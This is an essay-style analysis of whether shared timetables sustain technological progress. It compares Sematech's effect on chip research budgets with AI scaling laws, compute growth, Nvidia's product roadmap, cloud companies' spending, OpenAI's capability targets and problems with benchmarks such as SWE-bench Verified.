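### Sematech and research budgets

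A timetable could sustain itself by making firms confident enough to spend more on research. It could also help them avoid duplicating each other's work and so spend less. Irwin and Klenow compared these two possibilities by studying Sematech.

They collected accounts from 71 American firms for 1970 to 1993, including six of Sematech's 14 original members. For each firm, they compared research spending as a share of sales before and after Sematech began, adjusting for the firm's age, its usual research level and conditions in each year. Membership appeared to lower research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. The members in the sample sold $20.7 billion of products in 1991, so a reduction of 1.4 percent of sales came to about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of all research spending in the sample.

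Irwin and Klenow concluded that Sematech's members mainly saved money by sharing results. Under this interpretation, each firm got the same useful knowledge for less money, so Sematech made the existing pace cheaper but not necessarily faster. Irwin and Klenow also tried to measure the effect on productivity directly, but the figures varied too much from year to year to be informative.

Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, re-examined the data behind the estimate and found that only 48 of the 71 firms designed or made integrated circuits. Two sets of results had appeared under each other's headings, and a reported reduction of 1.04 percentage points should have been 0.01. The larger estimates that gave more weight to big firms still held after this correction, but Flamm and Wang could not reproduce many of the other published figures.

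Flamm and Wang then added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998. The margins of error grew, although more data should have made the estimate more precise. They still thought Sematech had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but they had limited confidence in the method.

They also disputed that a consortium's purpose can be inferred from its effect on research spending. Suppose two firms must each complete three preliminary projects before they can start profitable projects of their own. If neither can afford all the preliminary work, neither begins. If they share the work, each pays half as much, and both may go on to do research they would not otherwise have done. A consortium that only shares results can therefore increase total research, and a consortium that reduces total research may still speed up progress.

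The research budgets of toolmakers matter more for the suppliers' game than those of chipmakers. If coordination made suppliers confident that others would be ready, they should have invested more. Flamm and Wang looked for this effect among equipment and materials firms that had joined Sematech's partner organization for suppliers. Most of their estimates showed slightly higher research spending, but none was distinguishable from zero. The firms varied so much that the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

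Another weakness is timing, because Sematech adopted its plan to shorten the interval between nodes in 1992 and Irwin and Klenow's data end the following year. Flamm and Wang, whose longer data cover the years when the cycle sped up, noticed that research jumped as a share of the industry's sales in 1998. They speculated that Sematech's members could hold back while other firms hurried to catch up. But the share could also have jumped because sales fell while firms kept research going, as firms protecting a timetable would.

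In *Government as Network Catalyst*, Whetsell, Siciliano and colleagues (2019) analysed alliances among 451 organizations in the semiconductor industry between 1987 and 1999 to find out whether Sematech strengthened firms' tendency to seek partners that already had many partners. A network centred on a few well-connected firms could spread plans and expectations quickly. However, alliance records don't include the dates of new technology nodes, so they can't establish whether those nodes arrived sooner.

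After federal funding for Sematech ended, its members kept paying for it and contributed more than before. This may be the clearest evidence that it was useful to them. But they might have paid to save on research, to influence suppliers or to learn about competitors' plans, even if the consortium had no effect on the pace.

### Steady progress without a roadmap

Flamm wrote in 2009 that semiconductors were the only global high-technology industry in which all the major producers coordinated new manufacturing technology in such detail. Other technologies therefore make a useful comparison, because steady improvement should be rare among them if it requires joint planning.

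Some trends began before anyone could have used them as targets. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* notes that the cost of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law quite well over part of its history. Ford stopped making the car in 1927, nine years before Wright published his paper. Ford's managers certainly wanted to cut costs, but they could not have been trying to follow Wright's curve. Similarly, the trend Moore first described in 1965 had begun in 1959.

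Steady growth supported by increasing research is also common outside the chip industry. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort in the whole American economy rose 23-fold after the 1930s, while productivity growth slowed by less than half. They found that corn, soybean, cotton and wheat yields also needed ever more research to keep growing, as research productivity fell about 5 percent a year. Because no committee set a growth rate for the whole economy, a fairly steady trend supported by ever more research is not a sign that people were working to a timetable.

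The most direct comparison is with hard disks, which improved almost as regularly as transistors in Farmer and Lafond's cost data. Among technologies that kept improving, chips were therefore not alone in their regularity. But the data include only technologies that clearly became cheaper, so they provide little evidence of how often progress stalls altogether.

Some trends also appear steady mainly because people notice and publish the steady ones. Kevin Kelly's example of the spaceflight curve is striking partly because the forecast came close, but anyone who extends enough curves will get a few close forecasts.

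These comparisons make it very unlikely that an industry needs a roadmap to improve steadily. They don't rule out shared expectations as an explanation, because firms can have those without writing them down. Supercomputer designers had such unwritten expectations, and makers of other products may have followed similar rules of thumb that never got a well-known name.

Chipmaking could still differ from other industries in how many separate firms had to be ready at the same time. Ford could improve the Model T by changing one part of its own factory at a time, whereas one late supplier could delay a whole node. Steadily falling costs in other industries therefore don't show that so many chip suppliers would have stayed coordinated without a shared roadmap. The best comparison would be another product that depended on as many independent suppliers and improved as fast, but had no such roadmap.

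## AI companies' plans for chips, power and spending

Computing for AI comes close to being such a product. A large AI data centre needs processors, memory, networking, a building and a power supply, mostly from separate firms, and it earns nothing until all of them are working. Growth in AI computing has been even faster than in chips. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has risen about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. At that rate it doubles about every five months.

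AI companies have no jointly written timetable like the one chipmakers had. The closest substitutes are a formula that relates compute to results, the product schedule of the main chip supplier (Nvidia), and the spending plans of a few very large customers. Whether these amount to a roadmap depends on which firms act on them and what those firms lose if the others are late.

### What a scaling law predicts

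A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's prediction error to compute, model size and data. In training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, called a token. Its error is larger the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the usual form:

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

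L is the model's error, N is its number of parameters (adjustable values), and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and researchers estimate A, B, α and β from smaller models. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute C is roughly 6 × N × D. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 80 times as many.

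If developers divide their compute between a larger model and more data in the best proportion, the formula reduces to

L = E + K × C^(−κ), with κ = αβ ÷ (α + β).

The exponent κ is small, about 0.05 in the scaling laws that an OpenAI team published in January 2020. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part of the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Halving it takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. Other values of κ are also small. *The Race to Efficiency* (2025) gives 0.048 as typical of large language models, and Lu's calculations use 0.063, at which ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by between 13 and 14 percent.

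Steady progress therefore requires exponential growth in compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the reducible error falls about 8 percent each year. If a company instead added one unit of compute every year, going from one unit to two would cut the error by 3.4 percent, but going from ten to eleven would cut it by only 0.5 percent.

In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the relationship more loosely, claiming that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it (quoted in MacKenzie 2026, *AI's Scale*). The two descriptions nearly agree because the exponent is so small that C^(−0.05) is close to 1 − 0.05 × ln C until C becomes very large. MacKenzie points out that a logarithmic relationship means diminishing returns.

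Unlike Moore's law, a scaling law contains no date. It predicts the error a model should reach with a given amount of compute, whether a company buys that compute next year or in twenty years. Belief in the formula could affect how soon companies pay for the next tenfold increase in compute, but it doesn't make the formula true. The growth of compute over time is therefore the only part of the trend that could be self-fulfilling.

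### Comparisons with Moore's law

Lu draws the closest parallel between Moore's law and AI, describing Moore's law as a "coordination device" in an industry whose technology made repeated doublings feasible. Lu writes that AI now needs repeated doublings in efficiency to keep further scaling affordable, but that it has no single accepted pace. Two estimates Lu cites are too far apart for a supplier to plan by both. In one, the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. In the other, the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, halving about every three months.

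Fortune (2025) quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying in late 2024 that scaling laws, like Moore's law, are empirical observations rather than physical laws, so some scepticism is healthy. He was not addressing whether trust in the trend sustains it. The online essay *Of Silicon Valley, AI, and the Laws of Infinite Growth* does call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, as part of a complaint that Silicon Valley is careless about what it calls a law.

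The further claim that belief in scaling keeps training compute on its trend is inferred from how companies use scaling laws. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) describes these laws as a powerful tool for driving investment, because a research team can propose a training run costing many millions of dollars and be fairly confident that it will work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many developers and investors have used scaling laws to inform major decisions. Altman has recalled that OpenAI's founders had a "religious" level of belief that the gains from scale would not stop. MacKenzie reports this belief but does not compare it to the shared expectation he had described among supercomputer designers thirty years earlier, which guided their work.

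The dates suggest that the formula itself had little effect on how fast training compute grew. MacKenzie cites a calculation by two Epoch researchers that training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s. That growth began long before January 2020, and Epoch's estimate for the years since is similar, at fivefold with a range of four to six. Researchers could have believed in scale without a formula, and MacKenzie traces the enthusiasm to 2012, when a neural network running on two Nvidia graphics chips won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. But researchers also learned from that result that larger networks worked, and a company could act on it without predicting what other companies would do.

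Sustained growth in compute also depends on customers, not just on belief in scale. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) argues that chipmakers kept Moore's law going for forty years only because other inventions kept giving people new reasons to buy computers; without those inventions, investors would have stopped paying for more transistors. If the argument is right, AI companies can keep compute growing on trend only while others find profitable uses for each new model.

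### How much of the growth is money

The compute in a training run grows because companies spend more on it and because each dollar buys more computing:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together these imply growth of 5.2-fold, close to the fivefold growth in its direct estimate. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the total depend on their logarithms:

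ln 3.5 ÷ ln 5.2 ≈ 0.76

About three-quarters of the growth therefore comes from higher spending and one-quarter from better hardware. The split is approximate because the estimates cover different periods.

An older analysis by Epoch AI divides the growth differently. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, companies used 1.69 times as many, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. By the same method, faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth, more chips for two-fifths, and longer runs for a third. More chips and longer runs both cost money, so the two analyses broadly agree.

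AI training costs have been growing by 250 percent a year, much faster than chipmakers' revenue grew under Moore's law. By Moore's figures, that revenue grew about 13.6 percent a year, which was probably enough to pay for the rising research effort. If training costs kept growing at the same rate, a company that spent $1 billion on a training run would have to spend $43 billion on one three years later.

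Training runs are also growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A training run that needs five times as much compute each year therefore doubles its share of that supply. Leading developers can manage this for now because, as Epoch AI notes, other firms still hold much of the world's AI computing capacity. Once the leaders hold a much larger share, their capacity can grow only about as fast as total chip production.

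Epoch's figures hint that AI companies do not adjust their spending to keep computing power growing at a constant rate. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Companies aiming for constant growth should therefore have raised spending fastest during the flat period. Sales of AI computing power did grow about sixfold in 2023, but that was far above the later rate, and companies compensating for poor hardware would have had no reason to overshoot. Epoch attributes the surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which gave companies a commercial reason to buy chips at any price.

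### Nvidia's yearly timetable

Nvidia publishes the nearest thing AI has to an industry roadmap. According to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*, the current series began in October 2023, when a financial presentation revealed that the company planned to update its AI products every year. Nvidia had kept its plans mostly private for a few years before then. The Next Platform attributes the change to the number of people trying to have money, land, power, cooling and machines ready at the same time. Nvidia extended the schedule to 2027 in June 2024, and to 2028 at its 2025 conference.

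In a 2025 speech, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he shows customers the company's roadmap two or three years ahead because they have to arrange land, power and capital that far in advance. He said new products would arrive "once a year, like clock ticks" (Rev, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*).

| Product | Nvidia's date | Petaflops per socket |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | In full production by the 2025 conference | 10 |
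| Blackwell Ultra | Second half of 2025 | 15 |
| Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 50 |
| Rubin Ultra | Second half of 2027 | 100 |
| Feynman | 2028 | Not announced |

A petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second. These figures are for arithmetic with very short, four-bit numbers, and they overstate how much more a customer gets for each dollar. Rubin Ultra doubles Rubin's performance by putting four chips in a socket instead of two. Nvidia could hardly get a yearly improvement from smaller transistors alone, because TSMC, which makes its main processors, introduces new manufacturing processes only every two and a half to three years.

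Nvidia has so far kept the most important date in its plan. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that the first production shipments of Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Other parts of the plan have been less firm. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a processor called Rubin CPX for delivery at the end of 2026, but left it off the roadmap in March 2026. Shilov's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (2026) reports rumours that Kyber, the new rack design for Rubin Ultra, would slip from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia, which like any toolmaker has a reason to keep promising the original date, said that its roadmap was intact but did not address the rumour.

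Nvidia's roadmap lists what one firm intends to sell, whereas the chip industry's roadmaps listed what several hundred people from competing firms thought they would all need. When Nvidia ships a product in the year it announced, it has carried out its own plan, which doesn't by itself make the roadmap self-fulfilling. Its dates could be self-fulfilling only if other firms acted on them and Nvidia needed those firms' preparations to meet them. For example, memory makers, builders and power companies might prepare for 2027 because they expect Rubin Ultra then, and Nvidia might be unable to sell it on time otherwise.

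Some suppliers do appear to prepare this way. According to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), Huang told companies at the 2026 conference that Nvidia needed much more capacity for copper cabling and optical connections, and had been working with them to prepare for the growth. In October 2026 Nvidia announced a design for complete data-centre modules, which Schneider Electric, Vertiv, Eaton and other makers of power and cooling equipment would help deliver in early 2027. Nvidia says the modules can cut installation time at a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days.

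Nvidia's Rubin socket has 288 gigabytes of fast memory called HBM4, and the Rubin Ultra socket is planned to have a terabyte of its successor, HBM4E. If Nvidia sold as many Rubin Ultra sockets as Rubin sockets, memory makers would have to supply about three and a half times as much memory, in a newer form, a year later. A memory company that builds its factory early will have expensive idle equipment if Kyber, the rack designed for Rubin Ultra, is delayed, but Nvidia can't ship Rubin Ultra if the memory is late.

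### The cloud companies' budgets

Four companies, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft, buy much of this equipment. After they reported first-quarter earnings, Tom's Hardware put their combined planned capital spending for 2026 at about $725 billion, up 77 percent from $410 billion in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares what they said in January with their plans in July and October.

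| Company | Plan in January 2026 ($ billion) | Plan in July 2026 ($ billion) | Change by October 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | None |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | None |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | Low end up 5 |
| Microsoft | about 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | Down 5 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | High end down 5 |

The companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. If performance per dollar also rose by 49 percent, their spending would buy about 2.7 times as much computing, close to Epoch's estimate for the growth in chip sales. The comparison is rough because the spending also covers buildings and for some companies, warehouses unrelated to AI.

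These budgets are a poor substitute for a 15-year roadmap. They cover one year, and the companies raised them by $80 billion or more within six months. For 2027, the companies have said only that spending will rise, in phrases such as "increase significantly". A chip supplier deciding how much to build for 2029 can learn almost nothing from them.

Signed contracts are more informative. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not begun. The purchase commitments equal about four and a half years of its capital spending at the third quarter's rate. Unlike a toolmaker working to the chip industry's roadmaps, a supplier with an Alphabet contract knows it has a buyer, so it can prepare for a larger market even if it doubts the trend.

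Not every large buyer plans to keep increasing its spending exponentially. Taiwan's United Daily News, in *Three Cloud Giants to Raise Capital Spending*, reports that Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, when it intends to pay for growth from its own income. OpenAI's compute plans run to 2030, two years beyond the end of Nvidia's published timetable, CNA reported in September 2026. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 compute budget. That is close to the 3.5-fold yearly rise in training costs, although the budget also covers research and running models for customers.

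### Who pays when a supplier is late

In the suppliers' game, a supplier that hurried earned less than a slow one if another supplier was late. AI companies have already faced this problem. Microsoft expected to spend $50 billion between July and September 2026 but spent $45.2 billion, according to United Daily News's *Microsoft's Capital Spending Falls Short of Expectations*. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that outside firms were late delivering computing capacity that Microsoft had arranged to rent. Microsoft moved part of the spending into the first half of 2027. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent AI processors to customers including Microsoft, fell about 5 percent after the announcement.

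Investors evidently thought the rental companies would bear much of the loss. A rental company typically has to pay for chips and buildings before its customer starts paying, so if a power connection is six months late, it owes six months of interest while collecting no rent. Microsoft also has to wait, but it has other businesses and other suppliers.

Meta has arranged for outside investors to commit much of the money for its data centres before it starts paying rent. According to Fitzgerald, Meta owns 20 percent of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and will start paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029. The other owners must provide about $33 billion well before then. They will lose most if the buildings are ready before Nvidia's chips or the electricity, unless the leases require Meta to pay anyway.

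Nvidia has taken on some of its customers' risk through guarantees, which Observer reports could cost it up to $118 billion. Up to $105 billion of that is for one campus that SB Energy is building in Ohio, where OpenAI plans to lease space for Nvidia hardware. The guarantees take effect one building at a time, and Nvidia had paid nothing on them by late October 2026.

A guarantee of this kind can change the outcome of the suppliers' game, in which a fast supplier earned 3 if another was late, while a slow supplier earned 5. If someone promised to pay a fast supplier at least 2 whenever another was late, no supplier would lose by hurrying. If they all then delivered on time, the guarantor would pay nothing. Deposit insurance works the same way against the rumour in Merton's parable, because depositors who know they will be repaid have no reason to rush to withdraw their money.

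Nvidia's guarantee can't create demand for computing. If OpenAI turns out to need less capacity than it planned, Nvidia would have to pay even if the Ohio buildings opened on time, just as one of its largest users was cutting back. The most Nvidia could owe for Ohio is nearly as much as its revenue of $115.8 billion in the latest quarter. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang, has told investors that Nvidia is "rigorously evaluating" future guarantees as other sources of capital become available.

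Nvidia's guarantees are better evidence for the self-fulfilling account than anything in Huang's speeches. Nvidia would not need to offer them if lenders and builders already trusted the timetable. They suggest that a published schedule wasn't enough and that a wealthy firm had to back it.

### Plans that events overtook

Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, the model before it. This suggests that OpenAI was not treating training compute as a target to raise with each major model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws implied. A model can reach the technical quality that scaling laws predict without attracting enough paying customers.

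The industry's trend can continue even when one company leaves it, because xAI or another developer may train a larger model, much as Japanese firms kept the 64-kilobit memory chip on schedule. But OpenAI published the 2020 scaling laws, and its founders had believed in scale most strongly. If even OpenAI reduced its training compute when another approach looked like better value, it felt little obligation to follow the trend.

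Anthropic, by contrast, underestimated its growth. The French technology site Clubic reported in May 2026 that the company had planned its capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of about 80 times in the first quarter. Annual rates exaggerate the difference within a single quarter, when usage grew by a factor of about 3 and the plan allowed for about 1.8.

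Planning for a tenfold yearly increase shows that the company expected exponential growth. But the shared expectation did not set the pace, since customers arrived much faster than planned. Lease prices for older chips have since exceeded expectations too. Huang said in his 2025 speech that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to Nvidia's previous generation of chips. But by November 2026, according to Kress, customers renewing their leases on Hopper chips were agreeing to pay up to twice the original rate. Kress was speaking for Nvidia, which benefits from reports of strong demand, but a shortage would also explain why buyers raised their budgets during the year.

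Growing demand therefore explains much of the spending in 2026, even if the companies share no timetable. MacKenzie mentions another motive, the widespread belief that AI is a "winner takes all" business in which a slightly better model could bring huge rewards. This belief about competitors could keep every company spending beyond the point where the returns justify it. But the companies would then be racing one another without aiming for a particular growth rate, and such a race doesn't require compute to grow fivefold a year instead of three- or eightfold.

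### How the trend would bend

Money is the most visible limit. Fitzgerald finds that the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion the year before. In the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, an article on the Italian regional news site LaC News24, reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months.

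Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, unless the industry agrees to slow down. That would be only about 37 percent more than in 2026. If performance per dollar kept rising at its recent rate, new computing capacity would then roughly double in a year instead of growing 2.5-fold. LaC News24 cites a higher estimate from Bank of America, up to $1,163 billion, which might include more companies. Even that would be slower growth than in 2026. A shortage of money would probably appear as a gradual fall in the growth rate, which is easy to overlook when spending sets a record every year.

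Higher memory prices have a similar effect. Hood named higher memory and storage costs as one reason Microsoft's spending would accelerate in early 2027. If memory makes up a quarter of a server's price and doubles in price, the server costs 25 percent more and a fixed budget buys 20 percent fewer servers. Analysts who track only spending would see the trend continue while the amount of computing fell behind it.

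Power is a harder limit, because processors can't run without it. A rack of Rubin Ultra processors draws 600 kilowatts, so a gigawatt can supply at most about 1,700 racks, and fewer after cooling. MacKenzie describes a gas-fired plant under construction in Pennsylvania that will generate 4.4 gigawatts, more than Scotland uses at its winter peak. Epoch AI estimates that companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years. A site begun in late 2026 would therefore open around the end of 2028, in time for Feynman, the last chip generation on Nvidia's timetable. Its owner has to commit to the land and the power connection two chip generations before the processors exist. If the connection is late, capacity stays flat and then jumps when the site opens, so a power shortage would make growth uneven before slowing it.

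Lu gives a formula for how much compute a company can accumulate if it uses the same money and power every year and improves only its efficiency. With β doublings in efficiency a year, the total after t years is

C = C₀ × (1 + (2^(βt) − 1) ÷ (β × ln 2))

where C₀ is the compute that one year's resources would provide at the starting efficiency. The table applies this to ten years, with an exponent of 0.05 for the scaling law. The last two rows use the same formula for compute that grows at the given rate for any reason, including higher spending.

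| Assumption | Compute after ten years | Reducible error left |
|---|---|---|
| Constant resources, no gain in efficiency | 11 times | 89% |
| Constant resources, efficiency doubles every two years | 90 times | 80% |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year, like chip sales | about 10,000 times | 63% |
| Compute grows fivefold a year, like training runs | about 6 million times | 46% |

If AI budgets stopped growing and efficiency improved only at the pace of Moore's law, ten years of work would reduce AI models' error by about a fifth. Chipmakers could sustain their trend for decades by increasing research effort several percent a year, but AI developers would lose most of their rate of progress almost as soon as spending stopped multiplying.

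Limits on training time and data would also slow the growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training runs have been lengthening 1.4-fold a year and would last a full year by about 2029, with a range from 2026 to 2036. Developers are unlikely to extend runs much beyond that. If they stopped lengthening runs and did not buy chips faster to compensate, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

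Data is a different kind of limit because companies can't order more human writing from a supplier. If α and β in the scaling law are equal, extra compute is best used to increase model size and data in the same proportion, so each grows as the square root of compute. Fivefold annual growth in compute then requires about 2.2 times as much data each year. MacKenzie quotes Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder, as saying that compute keeps growing but data doesn't, because "we have but one internet". One specialist MacKenzie interviewed raised the possibility that AI systems could produce their own reliable training data. Lonneke van der Plas, who works on Maltese, warned him that much of the Maltese text online is poor machine translation, and that a model trained on all of it is much worse than one trained on a careful selection.

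## AI capability targets, benchmarks and agreements on pace

AI companies also set targets for what their models should be able to do. Such a target could keep progress steady even if budgets rose and fell, because a company running late could move staff and chips onto the delayed work. The chip industry's roadmaps gave a date and a quantity that outsiders could measure. OpenAI's best-known targets have dates, but the company decides what counts as reaching them.

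### OpenAI's two dates

On 28 October 2025, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman warned that OpenAI might "totally fail", according to *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Altman called the dates goals, while The Information called them a prediction by Pachocki, a distinction that is hard to draw when a company forecasts its own work.

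TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that Altman also said OpenAI would define the 2028 goal itself "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Descriptions of both goals have varied since then. The table compares The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, which covered the first announcement, with Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

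| Described in | Research intern, September 2026 | Automated researcher, 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, The Decoder | Significantly speeds up human research | Fully autonomous, runs its own projects |
| March 2026, Heaven | Handles tasks that take a person a few days | A research system made up of many agents |
| September 2026, OpenAI | Does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | Works under human supervision |

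On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built the intern "according to our measurements". Heaven had reported the few-days standard six months before the deadline, but the company gave no success rate that the system had to reach. It reported that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The definition allows that much help because it describes an intern that works "under human direction".

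OpenAI has some evidence for the broader promise of faster research. By mid-August, its research staff were getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every human working day, and experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began. However, OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown, and the company cautioned that research as a whole would probably not speed up in proportion to these figures.

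People could choose the version of Moore's law, the product and the date that suited them, but anyone could then count the components. OpenAI chose the definition, made the measurements and announced the result itself, so its success is weaker evidence that a target was met on time than a memory chip's arrival in the year a roadmap gave. If "under human supervision" replaces "fully autonomous", the 2028 goal has also become easier to reach. OpenAI may have changed the wording for safety reasons, since it says it doesn't yet know how to let AI improve itself fully without losing human control.

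The goal seems to have influenced what OpenAI did. Heaven reports that the company made the automated researcher its "North Star" and combined its work on reasoning, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to pursue it. That meets the first condition for a self-fulfilling prophecy. The second is that OpenAI would have progressed more slowly without the date. Anthropic offers a comparison because it published a forecast instead of a staged goal. In March 2025 it told the US government to expect "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027 that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons for doubting the forecast. By autumn 2026 Anthropic's researchers were also using AI heavily and progressing faster, so a company evidently didn't need OpenAI's deadline to reach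 roughly the same stage.

### Work aimed at benchmarks

Most claims about AI progress rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. Benchmarks can also steer development, because developers can train a model on tasks that resemble the test, choose between versions by their scores, and delay a release until they can advertise a new record. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, works best when a computer can check the result. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that a computer can check, so companies tend to improve fastest at the work they can most easily measure.

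SWE-bench Verified, which gives a model real bug reports from software projects and tests its repairs, is an example of how this can go wrong. AI companies long competed on it to show coding ability. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 after an audit, which The Decoder described in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6 percent of the set, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

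Those percentages imply a set of 500 problems, of which at least 82 were faulty. A model could therefore repair every bug correctly and still fail about one problem in six, or pass those faulty problems by reproducing a memorized repair. Near the top of the scale, a rising score might reflect more memorization as much as better programming. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

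Chip engineers could plot the same quantity for fifty years, but even a successful AI benchmark stops measuring progress once models answer nearly all of its questions correctly. Plotting a long trend in AI therefore requires combining several benchmarks.

### An index made from many tests

Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index. Methods of this kind give each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assume that a model's score depends on the gap between them:

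score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

where s determines how sharply scores rise. In the example below, ability rises by exactly 15 points a year, and s is 0.2. The numbers are invented.

| Year | Ability | Old benchmark (difficulty 145) | New benchmark (difficulty 175) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 5% | 0% |
| 1 | 145 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 160 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 175 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 190 | 100% | 95% |

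Scores on each benchmark rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off, even though ability improves at a steady rate. Replacing the old benchmark in year 2 reveals this steady progress, which neither benchmark shows alone.

Replacing a benchmark can also make progress look steadier than it is. If developers spend two years working on the old benchmark and the next two on the new one, the index can rise evenly while skills outside both benchmarks hardly improve. The link between the two tests is also sensitive to small differences in score. In the example, the year 2 model provides that link, and if it had scored 97 percent on the old test instead of 95, its estimated ability on that test would be 2.7 points higher, or about two months of progress. Glenn Lockwood makes a similar complaint about scaling laws, in a comment on an essay in which Amodei described a "smooth, unyielding increase"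 in AI's abilities. Lockwood thinks people now read scaling laws as jagged in detail but smooth overall, and compares this to the way people reinterpreted Moore's law so that it would continue to hold.

None of this explains why the index should rise at any particular rate, and the rate has changed. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Epoch AI calculated much of the series after the pace changed, so developers can't have been aiming for it at the time. The rise has been fairly steady since the change. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the top score went from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year.

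Companies can keep the public trend in AI capabilities steady by choosing which models to release. From August to October 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal records. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's data included three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi concedes that one could argue from public models alone that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump.

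Anthropic may have held those models back because of cost or safety, and there is no sign that it did so to keep the public trend steady. But that trend now depends partly on release decisions, much as Moore's 1975 graph depended on which chips he chose to plot.

METR's estimate is also rough. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, by METR's wider range, Anthropic's pace in October 2026 could have been 1.3 to 3 times its earlier pace. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published version, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

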